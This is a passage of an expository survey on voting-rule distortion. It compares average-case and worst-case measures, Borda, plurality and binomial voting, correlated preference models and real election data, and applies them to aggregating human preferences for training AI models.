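A developer rarely knows F, the distribution of people's utilities. Boutilier and colleagues show that the developer could instead learn a good scoring rule from sample populations whose utilities it has measured. The number of sample populations needed grows only slightly faster than the number of alternatives, and does not depend on how many people are in each population. Another approach, binomial voting, is designed to do well for many distributions at once.

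### When do scoring rules find the best alternative?

*Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) lets the rankings form any pattern and makes only the strength of people's preferences random. For each person, the model draws m numbers from one distribution, sorts them, and assigns the largest to the person's favourite, the next largest to their second choice, and so on. It can also multiply all of a person's utilities by a random factor, since some people feel more strongly than others about everything.

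The best points are again the expected utilities for each place. As the population grows, the resulting scoring rule comes within any chosen margin of the best average utility, with a probability that approaches 1. The random numbers and factors must have limited variance, which is a mild condition.

A much stronger condition is that people with one ranking do not feel systematically more strongly than people with another. The first example in this subject violates this condition, because Chloe, who prefers Y, cares five times as much about the choice as Ana and Ben, who prefer X.

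Pivato's result implies that Borda's points are the best ones for every symmetric distribution when there are three alternatives, because the middle place should earn the average of the other two. With more alternatives, the best points depend on the distribution. For seven alternatives and a normal distribution, the top four places should earn 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0 points on a scale from 1 to −1, whereas Borda would give them 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

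Pivato also shows when majority voting finds the best alternative. For any two alternatives, subtracting each person's utility for the second from their utility for the first gives a list of differences. The majority prefers the first if the median difference is positive, while the first has the higher average utility if the mean difference is positive. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the differences between X and Y are 0.2, 0.2 and −1. The median is 0.2 but the mean is −0.2, so the majority chooses X even though Y has the higher average utility.

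In many random models, the mean and median of the utility difference between two alternatives have the same sign for every pair. One example is a normal distribution in which each alternative has a different mean. A large population will then almost certainly have an alternative that beats all others by majority and also has the highest average utility. Copeland and maximal lotteries both pick such an alternative.

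### A thousand people and ten alternatives

Suppose that 1,000 people have independent utilities for ten alternatives, each uniform between 0 and 1. A single utility has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.289. The average over 1,000 people also has a mean of 0.5, but its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √1,000, or about 0.0091. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best alternative's expected average utility is about

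0.5 + 1.54 × 0.0091 = 0.514.

A random pick has an expected average utility of 0.5, so its average distortion is 0.514 / 0.5, or about 1.03. With a million people, the average distortion would be about 1.0009.

These low figures are weak evidence of how well a voting rule works. People's independent likes and dislikes cancel out, which leaves all ten alternatives almost equally good. Pivato considers this outcome unrealistic and notes that it makes any voting rule somewhat superfluous. Boutilier and colleagues used the same uniform distribution to measure Borda's distortion in 1,000 simulated populations for each of several sizes. The average was well below 1.01 for every size, and no population had a distortion above 1.1. But picking an alternative at random would also give an average distortion close to 1 in a large population.

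Caragiannis and Fehrs note that a random pick's average distortion is at most 2 for any uniform distribution over nonnegative utilities, whatever the number of people. For example, if utilities run from 0 to 1, the best alternative's average utility can't exceed 1 and a random pick's is 0.5 on average, so their ratio is at most 2. It comes close to 2 only with few people and many alternatives. With one person and ten alternatives, it is about 1.82.

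### The share of the possible gain

An older measure separates voting rules more clearly by asking how much of the possible improvement over a random pick each one achieves:

(chosen − random) / (best − random).

Each term is an expected average utility. A random pick scores 0% and a rule that always selects the best alternative scores 100%. Robert Weber called this measure effectiveness in the 1970s, and Samuel Merrill later called it social utility efficiency.

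Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, found Borda markedly more effective than plurality when there are three or more candidates. His formulas for large populations with uniform utilities appear in a transcription by endolith, in *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*. Applying them to the calculation above gives:

| Method | Expected average utility | Average distortion | Share of the possible gain |
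|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best alternative | 0.5140 | 1 | 100% |
| Borda | 0.5134 | 1.001 | 95% |
| Each person votes for their top five | 0.5117 | 1.005 | 83% |
| Plurality | 0.5070 | 1.014 | 50% |
| Random pick | 0.5000 | 1.028 | 0% |

Plurality misses half of the possible gain, but its average distortion is only 1.014.

For a scoring rule in this model, the share equals the correlation between the points a person gives an alternative and how far that alternative's utility lies above the person's own average. Borda's points follow the utilities closely, and its share, √(m/(m + 1)), approaches 100% as the number of alternatives, m, grows. Plurality gives zero points to both a person's second choice and their last, and its share is √(3m)/(m + 1), which is about 5% with 1,000 alternatives.

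Merrill's *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (1984) estimated the measure by simulation. Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting need different types of voting* reports results from his later book, in which plurality achieved 70% of the possible gain, approval voting 90% and Borda 95% with 1,000 voters, five candidates and impartial culture. Weber's formulas give lower values for five candidates, about 65% for plurality and 91% for Borda, but the same order.

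The choice of rule does not always matter much, despite the large gap between plurality and Borda. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) tested 54 voting rules on simulated elections from several models, including impartial culture, and found that most were about equally efficient. The few that did poorly included plurality, negative voting and the random dictator rule.

Unlike distortion, the share doesn't depend on where the utility scale starts, but it doesn't show how large the possible gain is. With a million people, plurality would still miss half of the possible gain, even though the whole gain would be only 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accurate Democracy similarly objects that subtracting the value of a random pick exaggerates the differences between rules. A developer therefore needs to know the difference in average utility as well as the share.

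### When strong preferences are very rare

Average distortion can also be large. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that for some distributions of utilities, every voting rule, even one that uses a lottery, has an average distortion of at least order m, where m is the number of alternatives. In their proof, each utility is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and 0 otherwise, where n is the number of people. The proof requires at least 6m ln m people, or 139 for ten alternatives.

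With 1,000 people and ten alternatives, each utility has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being 1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. There are 10,000 utilities, so on average just one of them is 1. The chance that there is at least one is about 63%. The expected total utility of the best alternative is about 0.68.
2. About 999 out of every 1,000 people value all ten alternatives at 0, so their rankings are entirely random. Anyone who does value an alternative at 1 ranks it first, but their ballot looks like everybody else's.
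3. Given the ballots, each first place is worth about 0.001 in expected utility, and lower places are worth almost nothing. The best rule is therefore practically the same as plurality.
4. Each alternative gets about 100 first places, and chance gives the winner about 116. The winner's expected total utility is therefore only about 0.116.

The average distortion of the best rule is thus about 0.68 / 0.116, or 5.9. A random pick has an expected total utility of 0.1 and an average distortion of 6.8. Counting the ballots, even with the best rule, achieves only about 3% of the possible gain in total utility over a random pick.

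The general proof gives a simpler but looser bound. The best alternative's expected total is at least 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, and no rule's expected total is above 4/m, so the ratio is at least 0.158m. A random pick's ratio is never above m, so no voting rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case over distributions.

The ratio is large, but the difference in average utility is very small. A random pick loses about 0.0006 per person here, compared with 0.014 in the uniform example, where its distortion was only 1.03. Whether 0.0006 matters depends on what a utility of 1 represents. If it represents avoiding a dangerous drug interaction, a developer should care about the loss even if it affects only one user in a thousand.

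The ratio falls quickly as strong preferences become more common. If each utility is 1 with probability 1/100, a random pick has an average distortion of about 1.5 and the best voting rule about 1.3. Asking each person about one utility as well as their ranking would keep the average distortion below a fixed limit for any distribution of 0s and 1s.

### Alternatives drawn from the population

In the metric model, a person's cost is their distance from the chosen alternative. *Of the People* (Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe, 2017) makes the alternatives random instead of the people. The population can have any arrangement in the space, including tight clusters of people who agree. Two alternatives are drawn independently at random from that population, and the majority chooses between them. The expected distortion is the average cost ratio over all such pairs.

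On a line, this assumption reduces majority rule's worst case from 3 to 4 − 2√2, about 1.17. The population that comes closest to this limit has three groups:

- Just under 50% of people are at −1.
- About 29.3% are very slightly to the right of 0.
- About 20.7% are at 1.

The majority picks the worse candidate only when one candidate comes from each end, which happens about 20.7% of the time. The group near the centre then gives the candidate at 1 a narrow win. That candidate's average distance from the population is 1.293, which is 1.83 times the 0.707 for the candidate at −1. The expected distortion is therefore 1 + 0.207 × 0.83, or about 1.17.

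Moving the third group to the centre would raise the ratio to 3 in a contest between candidates at the two ends. But that contest would never take place, because nobody would be left at 1 to become a candidate. Having more people at 1 would make the contest more common but the mistake smaller.

In other spaces, the limit on expected distortion for two representative candidates lies between 1.5 and just under 2. Expected distortion can reach 1.5 when nearly half the people agree completely and the rest disagree with each other almost as much as they disagree with the first group. A candidate from the scattered group then narrowly beats one from the united group, even though people disagree with the winner twice as much on average. Half of all contests pair candidates from the two groups in this way.

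If the two candidates are drawn independently from some other distribution, the worst expected distortion is exactly 2. This case is closer to that of a developer who samples two responses from a language model and keeps the one most people prefer. If people's costs can be represented as distances in a common space, the expected distortion relative to the better of the two responses is at most 2, even if the model's responses don't represent the population. The lower limits would apply if randomly selected users wrote the responses.

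Differences between voting rules reappear when there are more than two candidates. *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe, 2017) shows that expected distortion stays below a constant under Borda, however many candidates there are, and also when each person approves a fixed fraction of the candidates. Under plurality and negative voting, expected distortion can still grow in proportion to the number of candidates. With m candidates, no rule's expected distortion can exceed m + 1, because a distant candidate can win only if one is running, and few people are far from the centre.

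The spoiler effect explains why plurality does so badly. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and 98% of people have views that are close together but not identical, so they split their votes almost equally among the nearby candidates. The other 2% are all at one distant point. There is an 87% chance that at least one candidate comes from that point, and such a candidate wins with 2% of the vote, while each rival gets about 1%. The winner's average distance from people is then about 49 times the minimum, and plurality's expected distortion is about 43. Borda would place the distant candidate near the bottom, because 98% of people rank it below all the nearby ones.

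Merrill's simulations with voters and candidates in a space of political issues show a similar difference between plurality and Borda. When the five candidates were as widely spread as the voters, plurality achieved between 64% and 93% of the possible gain over a random pick, depending on the number of issues and how closely views on them were related. When the candidates were only half as widely spread, it achieved between −1% and 52%. Borda achieved at least 96% in every case.

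## How do real, correlated populations differ from the random models?

Impartial culture assumes that different people's utilities are independent, but real people's values are correlated. People often agree that certain responses are better than others, and many belong to groups with similar views. Both patterns can make the choice of response matter much more than the random models suggest, and both are visible in people's rankings. A minority may also care more than everyone else, which rankings alone can't show. Most existing data on what people want from AI can't show this either, because they record which option people prefer but not how strongly.

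### When people partly agree

Suppose that each person's utility for a response has a part that everyone shares, such as the value of accuracy, and a personal part. Let ρ be the correlation between two people's utilities for the same response, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single utility. With n people, the average utilities of different responses have a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

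If ρ is 0, this shrinks towards zero as the population grows, as in the earlier calculation with independent utilities. If ρ is positive, it tends to σ√ρ.

Take ten responses, a ρ of 0.1 and utilities with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289, as before. In a large population, the average utilities have a standard deviation of about 0.091, ten times the figure for 1,000 independent people. The best response then has an expected average utility of about

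0.5 + 1.54 × 0.091 = 0.64.

A random pick still averages 0.5, so its average distortion is about 1.28 instead of 1.03. It stays at 1.28 even with a million people.

When people's values are correlated, the choice of response matters more, but the best response is also easier to identify from the ballots. It leads the second best by about 0.05 on average, and a lead of that size gives it about 55% of the vote in a direct contest. With 1,000 independent people, the lead is only about 0.005 and the expected vote about 50.5%, so the second best can easily win by chance.

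### Blocs of like-minded people

The same correlation can come from a very different population. Suppose 1,000 people form ten equal blocs, each bloc agrees completely, and the blocs' utilities are independent, so the 1,000 ballots contain only ten different opinions. Two randomly chosen people belong to the same bloc about 10% of the time, so ρ is again about 0.1 and the best response still averages about 0.64.

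| Average distortion with ten responses and 1,000 people | Independent utilities | Partly shared utilities | Ten blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 1.03 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Plurality | 1.01 | Below 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Borda | 1.00 | Below 1.01 | 1.01 |

When everyone shares part of their utility, even plurality nearly always picks one of the best responses. When the population is split into ten blocs, the plurality winner is usually the favourite of only two or three blocs, and the others may dislike it. Borda loses much less utility than plurality in this case.

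Blocs can also shrink the differences in average utility between responses. If two equally large blocs have exactly opposite utilities, so that a response worth 0.8 to one is worth 0.2 to the other, every response averages 0.5. A random pick then has a distortion of 1, although half the people may be very unhappy with it.

### When a minority cares more

Suppose 900 people slightly prefer a blunt answer, with utilities of 0.55 for blunt and 0.5 for cautious. The other 100 need the cautious answer, with utilities of 0 for blunt and 1 for cautious. The totals are 495 for blunt and 550 for cautious, so following the majority gives a distortion of 1.11. If the 100 people cared as little as everyone else, the vote would still be 900 to 100, but the blunt answer would have the higher total.

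If a share q of people are in the minority and care r times as much about the choice as the majority does, the majority chooses wrongly whenever r is greater than (1 − q)/q. This threshold is 1.5 for a minority of 40% and 9 for a minority of 10%. Pivato's result on scoring rules in large populations does not cover such cases.

Longer rankings contain a clue about r, as *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) illustrates. Suppose 60% of voters rank A > B > C and 40% rank B > C > A. A wins a majority against each of the others, but Borda picks B. The minority places C between B and A, which may mean that it sees a larger gap between B and A than the majority does. If each voter's utilities were uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted to match their ranking, B would have the higher expected average utility, at 0.60 against 0.55 for A.

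This clue is unreliable, because the minority might consider all three alternatives nearly equal. It also depends on which other alternatives are available. Without C, the ballots would be 60 to 40 for A, and Borda would pick A. Noisy comparisons provide a different clue, but they can also hide which response is best, as they did in the earlier population with a small, intense minority.

### Models of correlated rankings

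*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) found that 54.6% of the papers it surveyed used impartial culture, even though researchers commonly agree that it is unrealistic. Four alternatives generate more realistic rankings and capture different kinds of correlation.

The Mallows model represents a population that broadly agrees. It has one central ranking and gives every other ranking a probability proportional to φ^k, where k is the number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to turn the central ranking into that one. If φ is 0, everyone has the central ranking, and if φ is 1, the model is the same as impartial culture. With three alternatives and a φ of 0.5, 38% of people have the central ranking and about 5% have its exact reverse.

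The urn model produces blocs of people with identical rankings. The urn starts with one copy of each of the m! possible rankings of m alternatives. Each person draws a ranking at random, then returns it with α × m! extra copies. If α is 0.2, the second person has a one-in-six chance of drawing one of the copies added by the first.

In a Euclidean model, people and alternatives are random points in a space, and each person ranks nearer alternatives higher. This fits the assumptions behind metric distortion. A mixture of Mallows models has several central rankings, each with its own group of people who roughly agree with it. *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation* (2013) used such a mixture. It also used an urn model, with α set to only 0.05 because larger values seemed to make votes too similar.

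None of these models is designed to represent a minority that cares more. The Mallows and urn models generate only rankings, so a researcher has to add utilities separately. Euclidean distances can serve as costs, but they limit how much people's stakes can differ.

### Comparing the models with real elections

Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, tested which models resemble real rankings. They used PrefLib, a public database that includes political elections, Formula 1 seasons and film preferences. The elections had between 3 and about 2,600 candidates. For each election, they calculated three numbers:

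- Agreement is mainly the average majority margin over all pairs of candidates, as a share of the voters. For the 23 people in the first voting example, it is 0.16.
- Polarisation measures how much better two representative rankings describe the ballots than one does.
- Diversity measures how far the ballots are, on average, from the nearest of up to five representative rankings.

They then drew a map in which elections with similar numbers are close together. Most real elections lie among those generated by three kinds of model: Euclidean models with 2 to 10 dimensions, Mallows models with moderate agreement, and urn models with an α between 0.2 and 0.5. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021) had placed nearly all real elections close to Mallows models on an earlier map, and some researchers concluded that the urn model was unrealistic. The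 newer map contradicts that conclusion. Many real elections also lie in an area of the newer map that none of the models reproduce.

The map shows no real elections near the extreme in which half the voters have one ranking and the other half its exact reverse. The closest cases include some elections for president of the American Psychological Association, where academics and clinicians tend to disagree. Two fully opposed camps therefore seem rare, at least in this database.

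However, the map does not show whether a minority has more intense preferences. In the example with 900 and 100 people, all three numbers would be the same whether or not the minority cared more. PrefLib is also a collection of available rankings and was not designed to be a representative sample of how people disagree.

### Majority cycles are rare in large elections

A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one by majority. A majority cycle can leave a population without one, as it did for the 23 people. Copeland and the maximal lottery both pick the Condorcet winner if one exists, so they can differ only in populations without one.

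Impartial culture makes cycles look more common than they are. With three candidates and a large sample of voters, the chance of a cycle under impartial culture is about 8.8%. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) proved in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that no other distribution gives a higher chance in this case, unless the underlying population already has a cycle. They conjectured that the same is true with more candidates.

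Under impartial culture, every pair of candidates is tied in the underlying population, so chance decides each majority in a sample. If most pairs are not tied, a large enough sample reproduces the population's majorities, but a small one may not. Suppose that 51% of a population rank A > B > C, 24.5% rank C > A > B and 24.5% rank B > C > A. A is the Condorcet winner, but it beats C with only 51% of the vote. A random sample of 101 people contains a cycle about 42% of the time, compared with about 2% for a sample of 10,001.

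*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) also uses impartial culture, to prove that a majority cycle among a language model's responses becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. But a cycle among poor responses is harmless if another response beats them all. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) puts the chance of a Condorcet winner among seven alternatives under impartial culture at 63% or more.

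Several researchers have looked for Condorcet winners in real data. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys in which voters in 59 countries rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. Todd and Volić's *BallotRank* (2026) examined ranked ballots from public elections and an online polling service. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a mixed collection that includes rankings of cities.

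| Data | Number of elections or polls | How many have a Condorcet winner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National election surveys | 253 | All but one | Barbaro and Kurella |
| US ranked elections | 538 | 536 | Todd and Volić |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 | Todd and Volić |
| Australian elections | 328 | All | Todd and Volić |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 74% | Todd and Volić |
| City rankings | Not stated | 37% | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* |

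Peru's 2011 presidential election was the exception among the national surveys, but it stopped being one when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the answers to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also mention a study of 196 parliamentary elections with less clear results. It usually found no party that beat every other, although it always found one that no other party beat.

The online polls are closer to what a developer with a few raters would face. Those with a Condorcet winner had an average of nine options and 33 ballots. With so few ballots, ties as well as cycles can prevent a Condorcet winner. Another 28% of the city rankings had a city that lost to no other but tied with at least one. Even with realistic preferences, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as options are added. In a spatial model with 15 voters, the chance falls from 98% with three options to 59% with 50.

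Cycles are rare in politics largely because voters judge parties by ideology. Barbaro and Kurella found that people gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left–right scale, and that this distance accounted for about half of the variation in ratings. This gives the metric model some support for political parties, but people may judge AI responses quite differently.

In 93.4% of the national surveys, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner, so Borda, Copeland and a maximal lottery would usually choose the same party. If people's preferences over AI responses had the same structure, the simplest form of RLHF and unconstrained NLHF would usually give the same result too. Plurality is more likely to choose a different party. In countries with proportional representation, the Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61% of elections. In the Netherlands in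 2017, the centrist party D66 beat every other party in head-to-head comparisons but received 12% of the vote.

A Condorcet winner need not be the option with the highest average utility, as the example with 900 and 100 people shows. The national surveys could help test how often the two differ, because they contain ratings from more than 420,000 people, which Barbaro and Kurella converted into rankings to look for cycles. Comparing the Condorcet winner's average rating with that of the best-rated party would give a rough estimate of distortion, if a rating of 8 means about the same to different people.

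### How much do people disagree about AI?

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the largest of these studies of AI preferences, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the best of four responses to everyday prompts. For most prompts, the responses differed on one of two dimensions from international research on values. One contrasts religion and tradition with reason and social change, and the other contrasts economic and physical security with individual autonomy.

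People within each country disagreed substantially, and every combination of the two dimensions had many supporters. But most people were near the middle, so the results look more like a Euclidean model than two opposed camps. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models on the same prompts. In English, the models' answers nearly always favoured reason and autonomy, and their range of values covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

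Developers usually ask people to compare responses that models wrote. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from the same model, only 15% of the sets contained one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%. If no response in a set reflects traditional values, even a distortion of 1 may be little help to people who hold them.

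Community Alignment, a public dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. Earlier datasets were smaller or came from fewer people. PRISM (2024) covers 1,500 people, and an older Anthropic dataset contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people.

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Most rules had broad support, but the votes also revealed two groups with different opinions. Conitzer and colleagues cite this exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, as a more principled way to write a constitution than leaving it to researchers. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank model responses and found that their views largely agreed with its published rules for model behaviour.

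*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes an experiment with 829 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China. Participants imagined a medical, financial or educational setting and chose between AI systems with different ethical characteristics.

| Data | People | What they reported | Individual strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Scores from 1 to 100 for responses | Yes |
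| Five-country survey | 15,000 | The best of four responses | No |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | The best of four responses | No |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 | Votes for or against proposed rules | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | More than 1,000 | Rankings of responses | No |
| Experiment on ethical characteristics | 829 | Choices between two AI systems | No |

PRISM is the only one of these datasets that records the strength of preference needed to calculate distortion. But just one person judged the responses to each prompt, so the data don't show how the rest of the population would value the same responses. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, but they chose only their favourite, so the data don't show how strongly they preferred it.

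Ten people are also too few to measure opinion on a single prompt, because the sampling error can easily be 16 percentage points. The dataset is better suited to finding patterns across many prompts.

### Who do these people represent?

Only the five-country survey used a nationally representative sample in every country. The polling company YouGov matched participants to each population by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States. Even so, five countries cannot represent the users of a global AI system.

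The datasets for training models are less representative. PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, and only 473 of them were in samples chosen to match the US and UK populations. Community Alignment recruited 3,603 paid annotators through a data-labelling platform, of whom 2,215 were in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM.

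Balancing a sample by age or gender does not make it representative in every way. People who do paid online tasks may be more comfortable with AI than others of the same age and gender, and their views may differ for that reason. The Peruvian election survey shows that who is sampled can affect the result. It had a majority cycle before weighting, but after weighting one candidate, Alejandro Toledo, beat all the others in 96.7% of the simulated repetitions of the survey.

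It is also unclear which population a sample should represent. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone affected by the system, which could include people who never use it. They note that some of these people, such as small children, might need others to speak for them. A sample of users would leave both groups out, though either group might have more at stake than the average user.

People's answers may also be less considered than the term "values" suggests. PRISM asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI model should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses the replies and treats them as first thoughts, because they are short and may reflect recent news or limited experience with AI. If many people have just read the same news story, their answers may agree more closely than their lasting preferences do.

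## Should the error be judged by the worst case or the average case?

Worst-case distortion assumes the most damaging strengths of preference that fit the votes, while average distortion draws them from a probability distribution. The same decision can score very differently on the two measures, and researchers have proposed several others that lie between them.

### One close vote

Suppose that 51 of 100 people prefer response A and 49 prefer B, and that each person's two utilities add up to 1. The developer follows the majority and picks A. The loss depends on facts that the vote doesn't show:

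- In the worst case, A's supporters are indifferent, with utilities of 0.5 for each response, while B's supporters have 0 for A and 1 for B. The totals are 25.5 for A and 74.5 for B, a distortion of about 2.9.
- If both sides care equally on average, A has the higher total and the distortion is 1.
- If A's supporters have an average utility of 0.6 for their favourite and B's supporters 0.9 for theirs, the totals are 35.5 for A and 64.5 for B, a distortion of about 1.8.

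B becomes the better choice once its supporters care roughly 4% more than A's supporters, since 51/49 is about 1.04. The worst-case distortion is smaller when the vote is more lopsided. If a share q of people prefer the majority's choice, its worst-case distortion is (2 − q)/q, which falls from 2.9 at 51% to 1.2 at 90%.

### The argument for the worst case

All the populations above cast identical votes, so a developer can't use the votes to check an assumed probability distribution over how strongly people feel. A worst-case guarantee covers all of these populations, and it still holds if different people start using the system after its release.

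The number of separate decisions matters too. A town that holds elections for decades can expect good results to offset some of the bad ones, but a developer that deploys one model to everybody is closer to making a single decision. Suppose a training method has a 1% chance of going badly wrong on any given prompt. If mistakes on different prompts are independent, about 100 of 10,000 prompts will go wrong, and the average describes the model well. But if the mistakes all have the same cause, such as a pool of raters that leaves out the people with the most at stake, there could be a 99% chance that no prompts go wrong and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is the same, but the developer will get only one of those two outcomes.

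This argument is strongest for choices a developer makes once, such as a written principle that shapes every answer, and weaker for unrelated mistakes about the length or tone of particular answers.

Worst-case guarantees for lotteries also rely on averaging, because they use the lottery's expected utility. In the 51–49 vote, picking A with probability about 50.7% keeps the distortion to at most 1.5, whatever the hidden utilities are. If the model draws again for every answer, people receive a mixture of A and B. But if the developer draws once and writes the result into a constitution, everybody gets the same response, and the best response could still be about three times as good.

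### Objections to the worst case

The population that produces the worst case may be very unlikely. In the 51–49 vote, the worst case requires 51 people to be indifferent yet all vote the same way, while the other 49 care as much as the scale allows. Caragiannis and Fehrs object that worst-case distortion gives such populations full weight however rarely they occur, so it may not explain why some voting rules do well in practice.

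The worst case also ranks rules oddly. With exact rankings and unit-sum utilities, it favours plurality over Borda, whose distortion is infinite. With only two alternatives, it cannot separate scoring rules that don't use a lottery, because Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, calculate that all of them have a worst case of exactly 3.

The ranking of rules can depend on the number of alternatives. The harmonic rule described earlier picks an alternative uniformly at random half the time, which gives it the best order of distortion among lotteries based on scores. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues find that with five alternatives, dropping the uniform draws lowers the worst-case distortion from 3.17 to 2.68. A developer who compares four or five responses at a time should therefore look at exact values instead of growth rates.

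### The argument for the average case, and its weakness

Average distortion describes the performance a developer can expect if the assumed distribution is right. It can also distinguish between rules that have the same worst-case distortion. It suits a developer who makes many unrelated decisions and cares about their total effect.

The answer depends on how utilities are distributed. For 1,000 people and ten alternatives, picking an alternative at random had an average distortion of 1.03 with uniform utilities but 6.8 when strong preferences were very rare. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule comes within a fixed factor of the best expected utility for every distribution of utilities between 0 and 1. A rule that is optimal for one distribution can be almost worthless for another, even if the two differ in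 only a tiny share of cases. Borda, however, remains nearly optimal for any distribution close enough to uniform.

With two alternatives, the shape of the utility distribution matters less than the assumption of independence. Gonczarowski and colleagues show that the majority's choice has the highest expected utility for any distribution, provided that every utility is an independent draw from it. Both sides then care equally on average. If one side actually cares more, replacing a uniform distribution with a bell-shaped one will not reveal the mistake. They name the independence assumption as the main limitation of their work.

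### Distortion for the votes actually cast

Once a developer has collected people's rankings, a guarantee that covers every other possible set of rankings is less useful. The developer can keep the rankings fixed and take the worst case only over utilities that fit them. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues show that checking a few simple patterns of utility is enough to find this worst case, which makes it much easier to calculate.

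In a simple pattern, a person likes their top r alternatives equally, with a utility of 1/r for each, and gives 0 to the rest. Any utilities that sum to 1 are a weighted mean of these patterns. For example, utilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 put 30% of the weight on liking only the favourite, 40% on liking the top two equally and 30% on liking all three equally. The calculation is linear in each person's utilities, so one of the simple patterns always gives the worst result.

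To check whether a lottery has a distortion of at most d, take each alternative a in turn:

1. For each person and each r from 1 to m, calculate (1/r) × (t − d × P). Here t is 1 if a is among the person's top r alternatives and 0 otherwise, and P is the probability that the lottery picks one of those r alternatives.
2. Keep the largest value for each person. It shows how far that person's utility for a could exceed d times their utility from the lottery.
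3. Add up these values. The distortion is at most d if the sum is zero or less for every a.

Finding the best lottery is harder because d and the probabilities are both unknown and the formula multiplies them. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues replace each probability p(x) with the product d × p(x). These products add up to d, so the task becomes a linear program that minimises their sum subject to linear constraints.

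For the 51–49 vote, let a and b be the products for A and B. The program minimises a + b, and the two constraints that determine the answer are:

51 × ½(1 − a − b) + 49 × (1 − b) ≤ 0

51 × (1 − a) + 49 × ½(1 − a − b) ≤ 0

In the first case, B is the better response, A's supporters are indifferent, and B's supporters care only about B. The second case is the reverse. In the solution, a is about 0.76 and b is about 0.74. Their sum, 1.5, is the distortion, and dividing a by that sum gives A's probability, 50.7%.

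The program is fast enough for realistic votes. With 1,000 simulated people and 60 alternatives, it took less than 150 seconds, while the older program by Boutilier and colleagues did not finish within three hours in most of the models. A separate method calculates the distortion of any lottery without a linear program. A developer who prefers a familiar voting rule could therefore keep it and report how much its result might lose on these particular votes.

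Halpern and colleagues define distortion for language models similarly, using win rates instead of rankings. Their worst case covers only the populations that would produce the observed win rates.

This measure is less pessimistic in one respect, because an unlikely set of rankings no longer affects the result. The hidden utilities can still be the worst that the rankings allow, so picking A in the 51–49 vote still has a distortion of 2.9.

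### Expected distortion and binomial voting

Gonczarowski and colleagues take the worst case over rankings but the average over utilities. Like Pivato, they draw the utilities at random and sort them to match each ranking. Their expected distortion is the average share of the highest possible total utility that a rule obtains, so higher values are better and 1 is perfect.

One practical argument for requiring a guarantee for every set of rankings is that a rule might do well on average over all possible elections and still do badly in one of them. A journalist with the published ballots could then calculate that the expected loss in that election was high, though not the actual loss, because people's utilities never become public.

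Suppose everyone in the 51–49 vote has two independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1, that no longer need to add up to 1. B then has the higher total about 39% of the time, but usually by very little. On average, A gets about 98.7% of the best total. If the vote were 510,000 to 490,000, A would almost certainly have the higher total. The worst-case distortion under unit-sum utilities is 2.9 for both electorates, because a larger vote gives no more information about which side cares more.

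To use this approach without knowing the distribution, Gonczarowski and colleagues designed binomial voting. It gives an alternative in kth place

C(m, k) + C(m, k + 1) + … + C(m, m)

points, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With four alternatives, the places are worth 15, 11, 5 and 1 points. With three, they are worth 7, 4 and 1, which gives the same result as Borda.

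Dividing the points by 2^m gives the probability of at least k heads in m fair coin flips. Each of a person's m utilities has at least a 50% chance of reaching the distribution's median, ν. The person's kth choice therefore reaches ν with at least the coin-flip probability. This leads to a guarantee:

1. The expected utility of a person's kth choice is at least ν times the coin-flip probability.
2. These probabilities average one-half over the m places, because m flips give m/2 heads on average. The winner does at least as well as the average alternative, so its expected average utility is at least ν/2.
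3. No alternative can have an average utility above 1. The winner therefore achieves at least a share ν/2 of the best expected utility.

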